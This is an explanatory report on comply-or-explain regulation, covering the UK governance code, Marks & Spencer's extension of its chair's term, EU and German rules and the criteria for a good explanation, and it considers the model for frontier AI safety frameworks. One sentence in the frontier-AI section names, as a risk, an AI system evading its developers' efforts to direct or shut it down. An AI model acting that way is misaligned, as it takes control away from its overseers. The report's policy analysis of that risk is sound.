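# Comply-or-explain regulation as a model for frontier AI safety frameworks

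## What comply-or-explain means, and what AI safety frameworks are

Comply-or-explain is a form of regulation in which one body writes a standard and each company must either follow it or publicly explain why it does not. UK listed companies have worked under such a rule since the 1990s. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) writes the code of practice for their boards. Under Provision 19 of the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), a chair should not remain in post more than nine years after first joining the board, but a company may keep its chair for longer if it gives a clear explanation.

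Marks & Spencer, the British retailer, reached this limit in September 2026, nine years after Archie Norman became its chairman. In October 2025 the company had announced, in *Marks and Spencer Chairmanship* (2025), that Norman would stay for a further three years in principle, subject to a yearly review by a committee of independent directors. The board reasoned that the business was changing rapidly, that its growth strategy still had a long way to go, and that Norman would provide stability. Marks & Spencer's *Corporate Governance Statement 2026* (2026) added the need for continuity after a cyberattack. Shareholders re-elected him on 7 July 2026 with 97.57 per cent of the vote, according to Marks & Spencer's *Result of AGM* (2026). The vote against him was 2.43 per cent, compared with 0.50 per cent against the chief executive, so the extension seems to have lost the board very little support.

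Every comply-or-explain rule has five parts: a standard, a statement of compliance, an explanation, a reader and a sanction. The standard here is the Code, which was written by the FRC rather than by Marks & Spencer. It contains broad aims called principles, which every covered company must apply in some way, and specific practices called provisions, such as the nine-year limit, which a company may depart from. In the statement of compliance, published in its annual report, the company either confirms that it followed every provision for the whole year or names those it did not. The explanation gives the reasons for each departure.

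The reader is whoever judges those reasons. For a listed company, this means its shareholders and the proxy advisers who recommend to large investors how to vote. The sanction is what the reader can do if the reasons are unconvincing. Investors can vote against directors, press the board for change or sell their shares, a penalty usually called the market sanction. No official decides whether Norman should stay. In its questions and answers on the Code, the FRC says that a chair who passes nine years need not resign, and it leaves investors to decide whether an explanation is satisfactory.

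It is arguable what counts as compliance with Provision 19, because the provision allows an extension "for a limited time" and a board might think that an explained extension complies. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) treats keeping a chair beyond nine years as a departure, and asks for clear reasons and the criteria the board used. Marks & Spencer has not yet had to take a position. Its latest governance statement covers the year to 28 March 2026, when Norman's nine years had not run out, so the company could report compliance.

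In its annual review of governance reporting, the FRC (2025) found that 25 companies had disclosed at least one departure from the governance code, most often over the make-up of the audit committee or the chair's independence and tenure.

### The Cadbury Report

Comply-or-explain dates from 1992. In May 1991, the FRC, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, after the wallpaper group Coloroll and Asil Nadir's Polly Peck collapsed without warning in their published accounts. Two larger scandals broke while the committee was at work. As Cambridge Judge Business School recounts, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International failed amid revelations of widespread crime, and investigators discovered after Robert Maxwell's death that he had taken £440 million from his companies' pension funds. Many people in business feared a heavy-handed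 response, perhaps a law prescribing how boards must work.

The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contains a short Code of Best Practice. The Stock Exchange intended to make every UK-registered listed company state whether it complied with the Code and give reasons where it did not. A company that ignored this duty could face the same penalties as for any other breach of the listing requirements, including public censure. From the start, the Exchange dealt with companies that failed to report, while shareholders dealt with those whose reports did not convince them.

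The committee preferred this approach to a statute because, it argued, a law would set a minimum standard and boards would be more likely to satisfy its letter than its spirit. It wanted shareholder pressure to spread good practice faster than a law would. It also accepted that companies differ, and asked them to follow the Code in light of their own circumstances, putting substance before form. Smaller listed companies that could not yet comply with some parts could give their reasons instead. The committee warned that if companies did not support the Code, legislation would probably follow.

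The committee believed that some of the recent failures and frauds would have received attention earlier if the Code had existed, but it conceded that no system of control could eliminate fraud without crippling the companies subject to it.

Official attitudes to the "explain" half of the rule have become much more favourable since then. In 1992 the committee told smaller companies that explained instead of complying that they should still aim for full compliance. The FRC now holds that when a provision does not suit a company, an explanation is evidence of better governance than box-ticking compliance. Provision 19 was also softened. An early draft of the 2018 Code appeared to impose the nine-year limit outright. According to Board Agenda's *Board chairs offered extension nine year terms new code* (2018), this raised concern about the effect on many sitting chairs, including 19 in the FTSE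 100, the index of the largest companies on the London market. The FRC then added the wording on extensions.

In *Comply or Explain* (2012), the FRC's collection of essays for the Cadbury Code's twentieth anniversary, the corporate governance scholar Marco Becht noted that every EU member state and more than 60 other countries had copied or adapted the Code, with the United States as the notable exception. Baroness Hogg, who chaired the FRC at the time and so was not a neutral source, credited the Code with changing practice faster than law could have. Her best example is the combined role of chairman and chief executive, which was common in 1992 and highly unusual twenty years later.

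Becht was less sure that the flexibility worked as claimed. He argued that having to explain is embarrassing, which pushes companies to conform even where a different arrangement might suit them. Dutch and South African code-writers tried to remove the stigma by changing the phrase to "apply or explain", with debatable results. Anyone who borrows the model could likewise see high rates of compliance because companies fear standing out, whether or not the standard is a good fit.

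### How it differs from other kinds of regulation

Norman's case would have gone differently under other systems. A binding rule would have forced him out in September 2026, whatever the board's reasons for keeping him. Under a purely voluntary code, Marks & Spencer could have kept him and published nothing. A system of prior approval, like the one for new medicines, would have required the company to persuade a regulator before extending his term. Comply-or-explain lets the company decide but requires it to explain its decision publicly, and leaves readers of the explanation to judge the decision.

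### Frontier AI and its safety frameworks

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI are among the companies that develop them. Lawmakers have treated the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough marker of the frontier. California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's 10^25, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff from the evaluation organisation METR.

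The risks at issue are severe, and three kinds come up in nearly every discussion. A model might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might carry out cyberattacks, or make human attackers much more effective. Developers or users might also lose control of a system that evades their attempts to direct it or shut it down. Official lists differ slightly. California's includes AI systems that commit crimes such as extortion or theft on their own, while the EU's adds harmful manipulation as a fourth risk.

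A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits the risks of its frontier AI systems. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes these frameworks as a new type of risk management, whose main purpose is to keep the risks of developing and deploying such systems at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer might typically commit to testing each new model for its ability to assist with biological weapons, and to holding back release until certain safeguards are in place. Frameworks also cover the role of outside parties in assessing risk and the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. California now requires large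 developers to publish a framework covering these topics.

A public or multi-party body writes an AI safety code, which applies to many developers. The main example is the EU Code of Practice of 2025, which AI developers may sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Among other things, it recommends that a model's evaluators have at least twenty business days of access to the model before its release. Like the nine-year limit on chairs, this is a specific figure, chosen by someone other than the company, that will suit most cases but perhaps not all. The corporate equivalent of a safety framework would be a rule on chair tenure that Marks & Spencer had drafted for itself.

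Whether a developer or an outside body writes the document affects what an assessment can establish. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews, which check whether a developer does what its framework requires, from adequacy reviews, which ask whether the framework and its implementation are enough to deal with the risks. A developer with a weak framework could pass the first and fail the second. It could also amend a commitment that had become inconvenient, since it controls the document. An outside code gives readers a common standard that no developer can lower alone. In practice the two kinds of document overlap, because a code can call for developers to produce a framework and specify what belongs in it.

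### Departure and breach

Comply-or-explain allows a company to depart from a provision of a code as long as it explains why. The FRC (2026) has told investors that a well-reasoned explanation for a departure is not a governance failure.

A breach is a failure to do what a binding law, or a developer's own published framework, requires. Suppose a developer gives its evaluators ten business days with a new model when an outside code recommends twenty, and it has made no promise about evaluation time. Under a comply-or-explain rule, this would be a departure, which the developer could justify with good reasons, for example that the model is a minor update of one the same evaluators have already examined at length. If the developer's own framework promises twenty days, the ten-day evaluation is also a breach. The same reasons do not excuse it, though they may affect how harshly people judge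 the company. California can fine a large developer up to one million dollars for each failure to comply with its own framework.

Public argument about AI companies tends to treat these alike, as broken promises, but they call for different remedies. If a comply-or-explain rule also covered breaches, a developer could make a commitment, abandon it and satisfy the rule with a paragraph of reasons, which would leave the commitment worth less than before.

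### Why the question arises for AI

Until recently, AI developers had little to comply with or explain departures from. The EU Code now provides an outside standard, which signatories have been expected to follow since August 2025. But practice is still unsettled. Homewood and colleagues point out that some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already deployed, so the level of safety at one company depends on decisions at another. The Cadbury Committee could say that its Code closely reflected existing best practice and that the principles behind it were well known and widely followed. There is no comparable agreement on the best way to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The argument for flexibility is therefore stronger in AI than it was for company boards, because a fixed rule could lock in a method that turns out to be poor. Bad explanations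 are also harder to spot, because readers have less agreed practice to compare them with.

Developers do not always accept outside codes. Meta declined to sign the EU Code, so it must show by other means that it meets its legal duties. Where companies have made commitments, outsiders often cannot tell whether they keep them. Homewood and colleagues attribute this to an information gap between the staff who carry out a framework and almost everyone else, including senior managers, directors and many employees. A duty to state and explain departures would put some of that information on the record. It would help only to the extent that the people drafting the statement know what their colleagues have done, and a company's board may need an independent check before it can sign the statement honestly.

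## How the rule is built in UK and EU company law

The FRC writes the UK Corporate Governance Code but cannot itself require companies to report on their compliance with it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial markets regulator, imposes that requirement through the conditions it sets for listing shares in London.

### From the Code to the shareholder

The binding requirement is in the listing rules. The FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* requires a listed company to make two statements about the Code in its annual report. In the first, the company describes how it has applied the principles, in a way that lets shareholders evaluate what it did. In the second, it states whether it has complied with the provisions and gives its reasons for any departure. If it departed from a provision that imposes a continuing requirement, it must also give the period of non-compliance.

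Companies must therefore report whether they follow the code, but they don't have to follow it. A company can lawfully keep the same chair for twelve years if it explains why, but it breaks the law if it does so and claims full compliance, even if all its shareholders are happy with the chair.

According to the FRC, the Code applies to companies listed in the FCA's commercial companies or closed-ended investment funds categories, wherever they are incorporated. Because the duty depends entirely on the listing, private companies of any size fall outside it. A safety code that relied on the same mechanism would therefore miss any AI developer without listed shares.

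Every company must apply the principles, under what the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) describes as an "apply and explain" approach. For example, under Principle F of the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code* (2024), chairs should demonstrate objective judgement throughout their tenure. Marks & Spencer can give reasons for going past the nine-year limit in Provision 19, but not for having a chair who lacks objective judgement. The principles are broad enough that this rarely constrains companies.

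The 2024 Code also added a new Principle C, in effect since January 2025, under which a board that reports a departure should explain it clearly (FRC, *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes*, 2024). Companies may not depart from a Principle, so on paper an unclear explanation now falls short of a mandatory part of the Code. But the change gave nobody a new power to reject unclear explanations.

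Some provisions contain alternatives, so the official number of departures understates how often companies do something other than the standard practice. Provision 5 offers three ways for a board to hear from its workforce: a director appointed from the workforce, a formal advisory panel or a designated non-executive director. A board that uses none of them should explain what it does instead and why it considers this effective. Provisions 25 and 26 refer to a separate standard for audit committees. The FRC says in its March 2026 guidance that a committee still complies if it implements only the points relevant to its company and discloses which ones it left out. Only a committee that ignores the whole standard has to declare a departure.

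Even so, the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) found that 39 of 100 sampled companies had departed from at least one provision, up from 25 a year earlier. The most common departures concerned chair independence, chair tenure and annual reviews of board performance.

Shareholders then decide what to do about a departure, and two provisions give them regular opportunities to act. Under Provision 18, all directors should stand for re-election every year. Under Provision 4, when 20 per cent or more of votes go against the board's recommendation, the company should say how it will consult shareholders about the result, publish an update within six months and explain in its next annual report what changed. Archie Norman's 2.43 per cent was far below that level. A board could depart from either provision and explain why, but it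 cannot opt out of the Companies Act 2006, which lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority vote.

Before publication, auditors have to review only the sections of the compliance statement that concern Provision 6, on how staff can raise concerns in confidence, and Provisions 24 to 29, on audit, risk and internal control. The listing rules do not require anyone outside the company to check what it says about its chair.

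### What the regulators can do about a poor explanation

If a company writes only that it has kept its chair for a tenth year "to retain valuable experience", it probably satisfies the listing rule. The rule requires the company to give its reasons but sets no test of their quality.

The FRC's *Corporate Governance and Stewardship mythbuster* says that the FRC reviews a random sample of 100 companies each year and may write to any whose explanation is poor, indicating how to improve. The Code gives the FRC no power to enforce against directors. The FRC has formal powers over company reports under the Companies Act 2006, but it describes this work as mainly voluntary engagement, in which it asks directors about apparent failures to meet reporting requirements and tries to persuade them to make changes. The FRC's *Corporate Reporting Review* states that the FRC cannot impose penalties on a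 company. The law firm Ashurst notes that the FRC raises governance points in these formal reviews only on the parts of an annual report over which it has jurisdiction. The FRC can also pass its conclusions about a company's reports to the FCA.

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can fine or publicly censure a company that breaks the listing rules, but these penalties apply to the duty to report. A missing or false statement would be a breach, and the FRC has found several companies that reported full compliance when they had clearly departed from a provision. The FCA has much less basis for acting against an explanation that is truthful but weak.

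The FCA treats a binding requirement in the same rules differently. A company with a controlling shareholder must be able to run its business independently of that shareholder. If it stops meeting this requirement, it must notify the FCA and describe the background and reasons in its annual report, much as it would for a departure from the Code. Under its guidance, the FCA may still take any action it considers necessary over the breach. The company's explanation only informs the regulator, whereas explaining a departure from the Code discharges the company's duty.

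This arrangement has long had critics. Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, pointed out that no UK regulator was responsible for assessing companies' statements, which left that job to shareholders and markets. He asked whether a public body should have the power to decide if companies really comply and if their explanations are adequate.

UK policy has since moved further towards codes in at least one area. The government had planned a law on audit and governance that would have required boards to make a formal statement about their internal controls. ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026) reports that the government dropped the bill in January 2026 because the changes would cost large companies too much. By then the FRC had written a similar requirement into the Code as Provision 29, which had effectively superseded the government's proposal,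 according to Mondaq's *Corporate law update* (2026). A board may therefore decline to make the declaration and explain why, which a statute might not have allowed. Few seem likely to decline, since 92 of the 100 companies in the FRC's 2026 sample reported that they were preparing for the declaration. The government still intends to put the FRC itself on a full statutory footing, and the FRC welcomed that commitment, according to Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026).

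### The EU directive and Germany's declaration

EU company law uses the same approach but leaves the standard to each country. *Directive 2013/34/EU* (2013) governs company accounts, and member states must write its requirements into national law. Article 20 requires a company whose securities trade on a regulated market to publish a corporate governance statement that identifies the code it follows, any parts it departs from and its reasons. A company that chooses to apply none of a code's provisions must also explain why.

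The directive requires auditors to give an opinion on the statement's description of internal controls over financial reporting and on certain information relevant to takeovers. For departures from the code, auditors only check that the company has provided the information, so they don't have to report a worthless explanation under this article.

The UK kept these requirements when it left the EU, and they now appear in the FCA's *DTR 7.2 Corporate governance statements*. A company that makes the two statements required by the listing rules also satisfies the parts of DTR 7.2 about codes.

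In Germany, section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act requires the management board and supervisory board of a listed company to declare every year whether the company has followed and will follow the recommendations of the German Corporate Governance Code. They must identify any recommendation the company has not followed or will not follow, and explain why. A government-appointed commission writes the code, which also contains suggestions that companies can depart from without disclosing it.

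The main difference from the UK is that German companies also make a promise about the future, while the UK statement covers only the year just ended. A German company that changes its mind mid-year has to correct its declaration. In a 2009 case about Deutsche Bank, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an incorrect declaration could allow shareholders to overturn the annual resolution approving the boards' conduct. Courts can therefore rule on whether a declaration is accurate, but investors still judge the merits of a company's reasons. A forward-looking declaration would also be useful in a safety code, because readers would want to know how a developer intends to test its next model as well as how it tested the last one.

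By 2011 the European Commission had concluded that companies' explanations were often poor and that few member states had specialised bodies checking them. It responded in 2014 with *On the quality of corporate governance reporting* (Recommendation 2014/208/EU). Like all EU recommendations, the document is not binding. It gives guidance to companies, governments and the bodies that write national codes, mostly on what a good explanation should contain.

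The Commission also advised code-writers to distinguish clearly between the parts that companies cannot depart from, the parts that work by comply-or-explain, and the parts that are purely voluntary. Without those labels, a reader cannot tell whether a company that ignored part of the code has broken a rule, must explain itself, or was free to ignore it.

The Commission took a cautious approach to monitoring. It called for efficient national monitoring within each country's existing arrangements and created no European body to do the work. ecoDa (2020), the European confederation of directors' associations, observed that countries continued to differ over the role regulators and auditors should play. The FRC replied to the Commission for the UK and defended the existing system. In *UK responds to European Commission's Recommendation*, its director of corporate governance argued that flexibility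 allows a code to set more demanding standards than hard rules could. He cited a 2014 survey in which 94 per cent of large and mid-sized listed companies complied with all the Code's provisions or all but one. That figure is consistent with his argument, but undemanding standards could also produce it.

### Sustainability reporting

Lawmakers have also used comply-or-explain where no code of practice existed. In 2014 the EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive added Article 19a to the accounting directive. The article applied to large listed companies, banks, insurers and other "public-interest entities" with more than 500 employees. They had to describe their policies on the environment, social and employee matters, human rights, and corruption and bribery. A company with no policy on one of these subjects had to give "a clear and reasoned explanation" for not having one.

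The law's weakness was that it did not prescribe what a policy should contain, so a company without a human rights policy could avoid having to explain itself by adopting a thin one. Companies did have to report the outcomes of their policies, which gave readers some chance of noticing that a policy was thin. In exceptional cases, member states could also let companies withhold information about impending developments or matters under negotiation, if disclosure would seriously damage their commercial position and readers could still get a fair picture. AI developers would surely ask for a similar exemption.

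This version of Article 19a is no longer in force. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) led to the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, which replaced the article with much more detailed reporting duties and dropped the sentence about explaining the absence of a policy. Lawmakers have since cut back those duties through Directive (EU) 2026/470 of 24 February 2026 (EUR-Lex), which came into force on 18 March, according to Simmons & Simmons' *UK Corporate Governance Update Spring 2026* (2026). Sustainability reporting is now compulsory only for companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, and smaller companies don't have to explain why they don't report.

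In finance, the EU removed the option to explain for large firms and kept it for smaller ones. Article 4 of the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation requires fund managers, insurers that sell investment products, and similar firms to publish a statement on how they consider the harm their investments may do to the environment and to people, or give clear reasons why they do not consider it. The rule took effect on 10 March 2021, and from 30 June of that year firms with more than 500 employees had to publish the statement. These firms must report how they deal with the harms, but they may still hold the investments.

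In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting Article 4 as part of a wider revision of the regulation. The article continues to apply until Parliament and the member states agree on a replacement and the new law takes effect.

The UK's climate disclosure rule for listed companies instead narrows the reasons a company can give for not complying. Under the March 2025 text of the listing rules, a company must state whether its climate disclosures are consistent with the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). If they are not, it must say what it left out and why, what it will do about this, and by when. In its guidance, the FCA says it would ordinarily expect consistent disclosures unless the company faces transitional difficulties in obtaining data or building models. It ordinarily expects disclosures consistent with the governance and risk management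 recommendations even from companies with those difficulties. A company can still give other explanations, but it knows from the guidance that the FCA may challenge them.

### Similar rules

Several other kinds of rule look like comply-or-explain from a distance. The nine-year limit on chairs helps to separate them.

Under a plain disclosure rule, a company would have to publish how long its chair had served but not explain it, because the rule would set no standard to depart from. UK listed companies report the sex and ethnic background of their directors and senior executives in this way. Readers can compare companies but have to decide for themselves what counts as a bad figure.

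Australia calls comply-or-explain "if not, why not". The Australian stock exchange's listing rules require a company to say which recommendations of the national governance code it has not followed, why, and what alternative practices, if any, it adopted. The UK listing rule requires only the reasons and leaves alternatives to the FRC's guidance. Australia also makes the recommendations on audit committees mandatory for companies in the index of the 300 largest.

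Under South Africa's King IV code of 2016, organisations instead "apply and explain". They are assumed to apply all the principles, and they explain the practices by which they do so. They do not have to list each recommended practice they left out. A company could therefore describe how its board preserves independent judgement without stating plainly that the chair had passed a recommended limit. This approach avoids treating a departure as an admission of fault, but it makes departures harder to find. The UK uses "apply and explain" for its principles and comply-or-explain for its provisions.

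A requirement to show equivalence is much stricter than any of these. In British health and safety law, for example, regulators approve codes of practice that describe how to meet the duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, but an employer may use another method. If the employer is prosecuted, prosecutors need only show that it did not follow the code on the point at issue. The court will then treat the legal duty as breached unless the employer proves that it met the duty in some other way. Cost, unusual circumstances or honest disagreement with the code are not valid reasons if workers lacked the protection that the law requires. Meta, which declined to sign the EU Code of Practice for AI, is in a position closer to that of such an employer than to that of a UK company with a long-serving chair.

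### Nasdaq's board diversity rule

The Nasdaq stock exchange in New York tried to apply comply-or-explain to board diversity, a contentious subject. In August 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a Nasdaq rule requiring most listed companies to have at least two diverse directors or explain why they did not. One was to be a woman, and the other a member of an underrepresented racial or ethnic minority or an LGBTQ+ person. A companion rule required companies to publish a table of their directors' characteristics.

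Opponents called Nasdaq's rule a quota, while Nasdaq and the SEC presented it as disclosure. In form it was comply-or-explain, because Nasdaq set a standard, companies could depart from it if they explained why, and Nasdaq would check that an explanation existed without judging its merits. A company that neither met the standard nor explained could eventually lose its listing, but the UK reporting duty is backed by the same kind of compulsion. The table of directors' characteristics was plain disclosure, since every company had to publish it whatever the makeup of its board. Opponents still had a point that the rule put pressure on companies, because if explaining is embarrassing, as Marco Becht argued about the Cadbury Code, an optional standard can change behaviour much as a compulsory one does.

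The rule failed in court for a different reason. On 11 December 2024 the full US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit set aside the SEC's approval by nine votes to eight, in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC*. US law lets the SEC approve an exchange's rule only if it is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The majority held that the diversity rule had too little to do with that Act's purposes, which it saw as chiefly preventing fraud, manipulation and similar abuses. It also found no established custom in the securities trade that obliged companies to explain a lack of board diversity. The dissenting judges thought the SEC had acted within its limited role in reviewing what they saw as a private exchange's disclosure rule.

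The UK has a very similar rule. The FCA requires listed companies to state whether women make up at least 40 per cent of their board, whether a woman holds one of four senior positions, and whether at least one director comes from a minority ethnic background. Companies that miss a target must say which one and why. The American judges ruled that the SEC could not approve the US rule, even though companies were free to depart from its standard. They did not rule against comply-or-explain as a technique.

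## What counts as an adequate explanation

In an adequate explanation, a company names the provision it has departed from, gives a reason specific to its own circumstances and describes what it does instead. A reason that would apply to any company does not justify an exception for this one. Unless the company describes its alternative, readers cannot judge whether that alternative still serves the provision's purpose.

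UK listing rules do not require a company that departs from a code provision to describe what it does instead. Sweden's code does, and in 2011 the European Commission asked whether the whole EU should adopt the same requirement. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'?* (2012) answered that the UK Code arguably went further already, because it encouraged companies to show that their own practice was consistent with the principle behind the provision. *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) doubted this, finding that UK companies often just named the provision and rarely discussed what they had done instead.

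### Three lists of criteria

The 2012 report describes two meetings in December 2011 at which senior investors and company representatives compared what they understood by "explanation". The FRC called the meetings partly because the Commission was considering a change that would have let regulators decide whether explanations were complete. The FRC wanted to show that the existing system could improve without that change.

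Participants thought a company should give the context and history of a departure and a convincing rationale for it. It should also describe what it was doing to address any added risk and stay in line with the relevant principle, and say whether the departure was temporary. They agreed that explanations should be understandable, persuasive and detailed enough for shareholders who could not simply phone the company.

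These points reappear almost unchanged as the five criteria in the guidance that the FRC published in March 2026:

- Context and background: the company names the provision, describes the circumstances and says why it is not complying.
- Convincing rationale: it sets out the alternative it has chosen and its reasons for choosing it.
- Risks and mitigation: it states any risks that the alternative creates, or might create later, and what it is doing about them.
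- Timescale: it says whether the departure is temporary or indefinite. If the departure will outlast the financial year, the company estimates when it will comply. If it is indefinite, the company says what might lead it to reconsider.
- Understandable and persuasive: it writes plainly and in enough detail for investors to evaluate the departure.

The FRC offers these as a checklist and leaves each company to decide how fully to address each one. It also suggests that companies consult their shareholders and report their support.

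The European Commission's 2014 list overlaps heavily with the FRC's. A company should explain how it departed from a recommendation, why, how it made that decision, and, if the departure is temporary, when it expects to comply. If it took another measure instead, it should explain how that measure achieves the aim of the recommendation or of the code as a whole.

The FRC's criteria do not cover how the company decided to depart from the code. Board Agenda's *FRC responds to governance recommendations* (2015) reports that when the Commission asked countries how they were following its advice, the FRC replied that the board agrees the governance statement and so must approve any departure and its explanation. This is only a partial answer, because a board can approve a paragraph in March about something managers did the previous June, and the reader still won't know whether anyone considered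 complying or argued against the departure.

The FRC is more explicit about risk, which the Commission covers only by asking for enough information to assess a departure's consequences. But the Commission says the information must be accurate. None of the FRC's five headings mentions truth, although the FRC does advise companies to give genuine reasons when explaining a chair's lack of independence.

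### Marking real explanations

The FRC quotes three explanations that it considers vague, all concerning Provision 9, which says a chair should be independent on appointment and should not also be the chief executive. One company reported that it had "fully explained and justified" the matter when it appointed its chair, so the reader has to find an older document. Another justified its chairman's appointment as a way "to retain their skills and experience and ensure continuity of service for customers". This gives a reason but does not say which skills, and almost any company could write the same about almost any chair.

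In another case, the non-executive directors concluded that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". The reader learns who made the judgement, which is more than the FRC's criteria require. But the sentence does not address the departure, because a chair can be effective without being independent. These are excerpts, and the companies may have given more detail elsewhere.

The FRC would expect a company whose chair is not independent to explain why, describe the risks this creates for the board and set out its succession plans. It would also expect the company to explain why a new, independent chair might not offer equal or better skills. This comparison is probably the hardest part to write, because showing that a replacement would be worse takes more work than listing the present chair's merits.

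In its 2025 review, the FRC gave examples of weak and stronger explanations for departing from Provision 21, which recommends an externally run review of the board's performance at least every three years. In the weak example, which the FRC paraphrased, the company used an anonymous internal questionnaire and considered this enough to encourage honest feedback. The company did not say when the last external review took place, why it had skipped this one or whether it planned another.

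In the stronger version, an external review was due in 2021, but the board's membership had changed a great deal over three years. Each year the nomination committee concluded that an external review would be of limited benefit. The company ran internal reviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024 using an outside survey, and the board would decide on the best method for 2025.

This is much more informative, but it doesn't meet every expectation the FRC lists beside it. The company gives the date the review was due rather than the date of the last one, and it doesn't commit to holding another. Its reason is also debatable, since a board with many new members might benefit more than usual from an outsider's view. By 2024 the company had been putting off the review for three years, the full recommended interval between reviews.

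The FRC's model of a good explanation comes from Rolls-Royce, the engine maker. Irene Dorner became chair of its remuneration committee on 1 January 2020, after Ruth Cairnie left the board. Under Provision 32, Dorner should already have served on a remuneration committee for at least twelve months, but she had joined this one only five months earlier. Rolls-Royce acknowledged the requirement and explained why it was confident in her anyway. She had attended six of the committee's meetings since joining the board, spent four years on the audit committee and joined Cairnie in consulting shareholders on the new pay policy. She had also spent two years running human resources for a unionised workforce of 55,000 at HSBC.

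The FRC credits Rolls-Royce with meeting all five criteria, which is slightly generous. The company doesn't state what could go wrong with an inexperienced committee chair or whether another director already met the requirement, and readers must work out for themselves that Dorner would complete twelve months' service in August 2020. Still, the dates and posts it gives are far more useful to a reader than general praise of her experience. The marks in the table are stricter for four of the examples than the FRC's might be.

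| Criterion | Chair kept for continuity | Internal board review | Postponed board review | Rolls-Royce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and background | None | Method only | Review due in 2021; many board changes | Predecessor's departure, with dates |
| Convincing rationale | Unnamed skills | Anonymity encourages honesty | External review of limited benefit for now | Dorner's relevant experience in detail |
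| Risks and mitigation | None | No risk stated; anonymous answers | No risk stated; outside survey | No risk stated; experience and preparation |
| Timescale | None | None | Decision due in 2025, but no commitment | Clear dates; end point left to the reader |
| Understandable and persuasive | Clear, not persuasive | Clear, not persuasive | Clear, partly persuasive | Clear and persuasive |

### Specific, true and sufficient

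The quality of an explanation has at least three components, though regulators and researchers often speak of it as one thing. An explanation is specific if it contains facts about the company that would not apply to most others. It is true if those facts are correct and the stated reason is the real one. It is sufficient if, assuming the company has described them honestly, the reason and the alternative justify the departure.

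An explanation can be truthful, specific or sufficient without being all three. A company could invent a detailed account of a failed search for a new chair, which would be specific and perhaps sufficient, but false. A company that writes "we value continuity" may be telling the truth without being specific. A newly listed company might say only that it has just joined the market and is recruiting independent directors, which many other companies could also say, but which may be enough for a few months. A board that says it keeps its chair because he is the founder's brother-in-law may be specific and truthful, but that reason is not sufficient.

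Anyone with the annual report can check whether an explanation is specific by asking whether it would still make sense with another company's name on it. Plagiarism software can help, but somebody still has to read the matches. Shrives and Brennan ran 32 explanations for combining the roles of chair and chief executive through Turnitin. Where these partly matched other companies' explanations, the shared wording generally came from the Code itself.

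It is harder for outsiders to check whether an explanation is true. Readers can verify some facts, such as when a director resigned, and the FRC has caught false claims of full compliance by reading what companies published. But only someone with access to minutes, emails or the people involved could find out whether the stated reason was the real one. Shrives and Brennan warn that managers might write an explanation that bears no relation to reality, or copy one from another company's report. Auditors have the access to catch some of this, but their duties cover the disclosure of certain departures, not the explanations. In Board Agenda, Shrives asked whether auditors should help draft explanations or even audit them.

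In its 2012 report, the FRC insisted that shareholders should judge whether an explanation is sufficient. There may be no provably correct answer. Donald Nordberg, a governance scholar at Bournemouth University, argues that codes of this kind rest on what reasonable people can accept in particular circumstances. He notes that more than twenty years after the Cadbury Code, researchers still lacked firm evidence that separating the roles of chair and chief executive works. A shareholder weighing a company's argument for combining the roles therefore cannot assume that the company is wrong to depart from the code.

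A regulator's clerk could check whether an explanation is specific. Checking whether it is true calls for an auditor or inspector with access to the company, and judging whether it is sufficient calls for a reader who understands the subject and has a stake in the outcome. A system that checks only for specificity will encourage companies to add detail, whether or not it is accurate or relevant.

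### How researchers classify explanations

Academic typologies differ in what they can detect. Shrives and Brennan (2015) concentrated on form. They assessed 646 explanations by companies in the FTSE 350 index, from 2004/5 and 2011/12, on seven characteristics:

- where the company put the explanation in its report
- whether it gave the provision's number along with a description
- whether it had copied the wording
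- length
- how easy the text was to read
- how specific it was
- whether the auditor had raised any concern

The study also counted passive verbs as part of its readability measure, because a company that writes "the Code has not been complied with" avoids saying who decided not to comply. It graded specificity on three levels. A specific explanation gives reasons relevant to the company's special circumstances, with details such as directors' names or years of service. A general explanation could apply to several companies. An explanation is inadequate if it identifies the provision without saying exactly why the company departed from it, or if it is missing altogether.

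An outsider can apply this typology consistently to hundreds of reports with little effort, but some of its measures are rough proxies. Shrives and Brennan treat 100 to 199 words as the best length and anything over 200 as too long, though they concede that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. The Rolls-Royce explanation runs to about 250 words, so it would miss the top band. A false explanation could also score well if it were well placed, readable and detailed.

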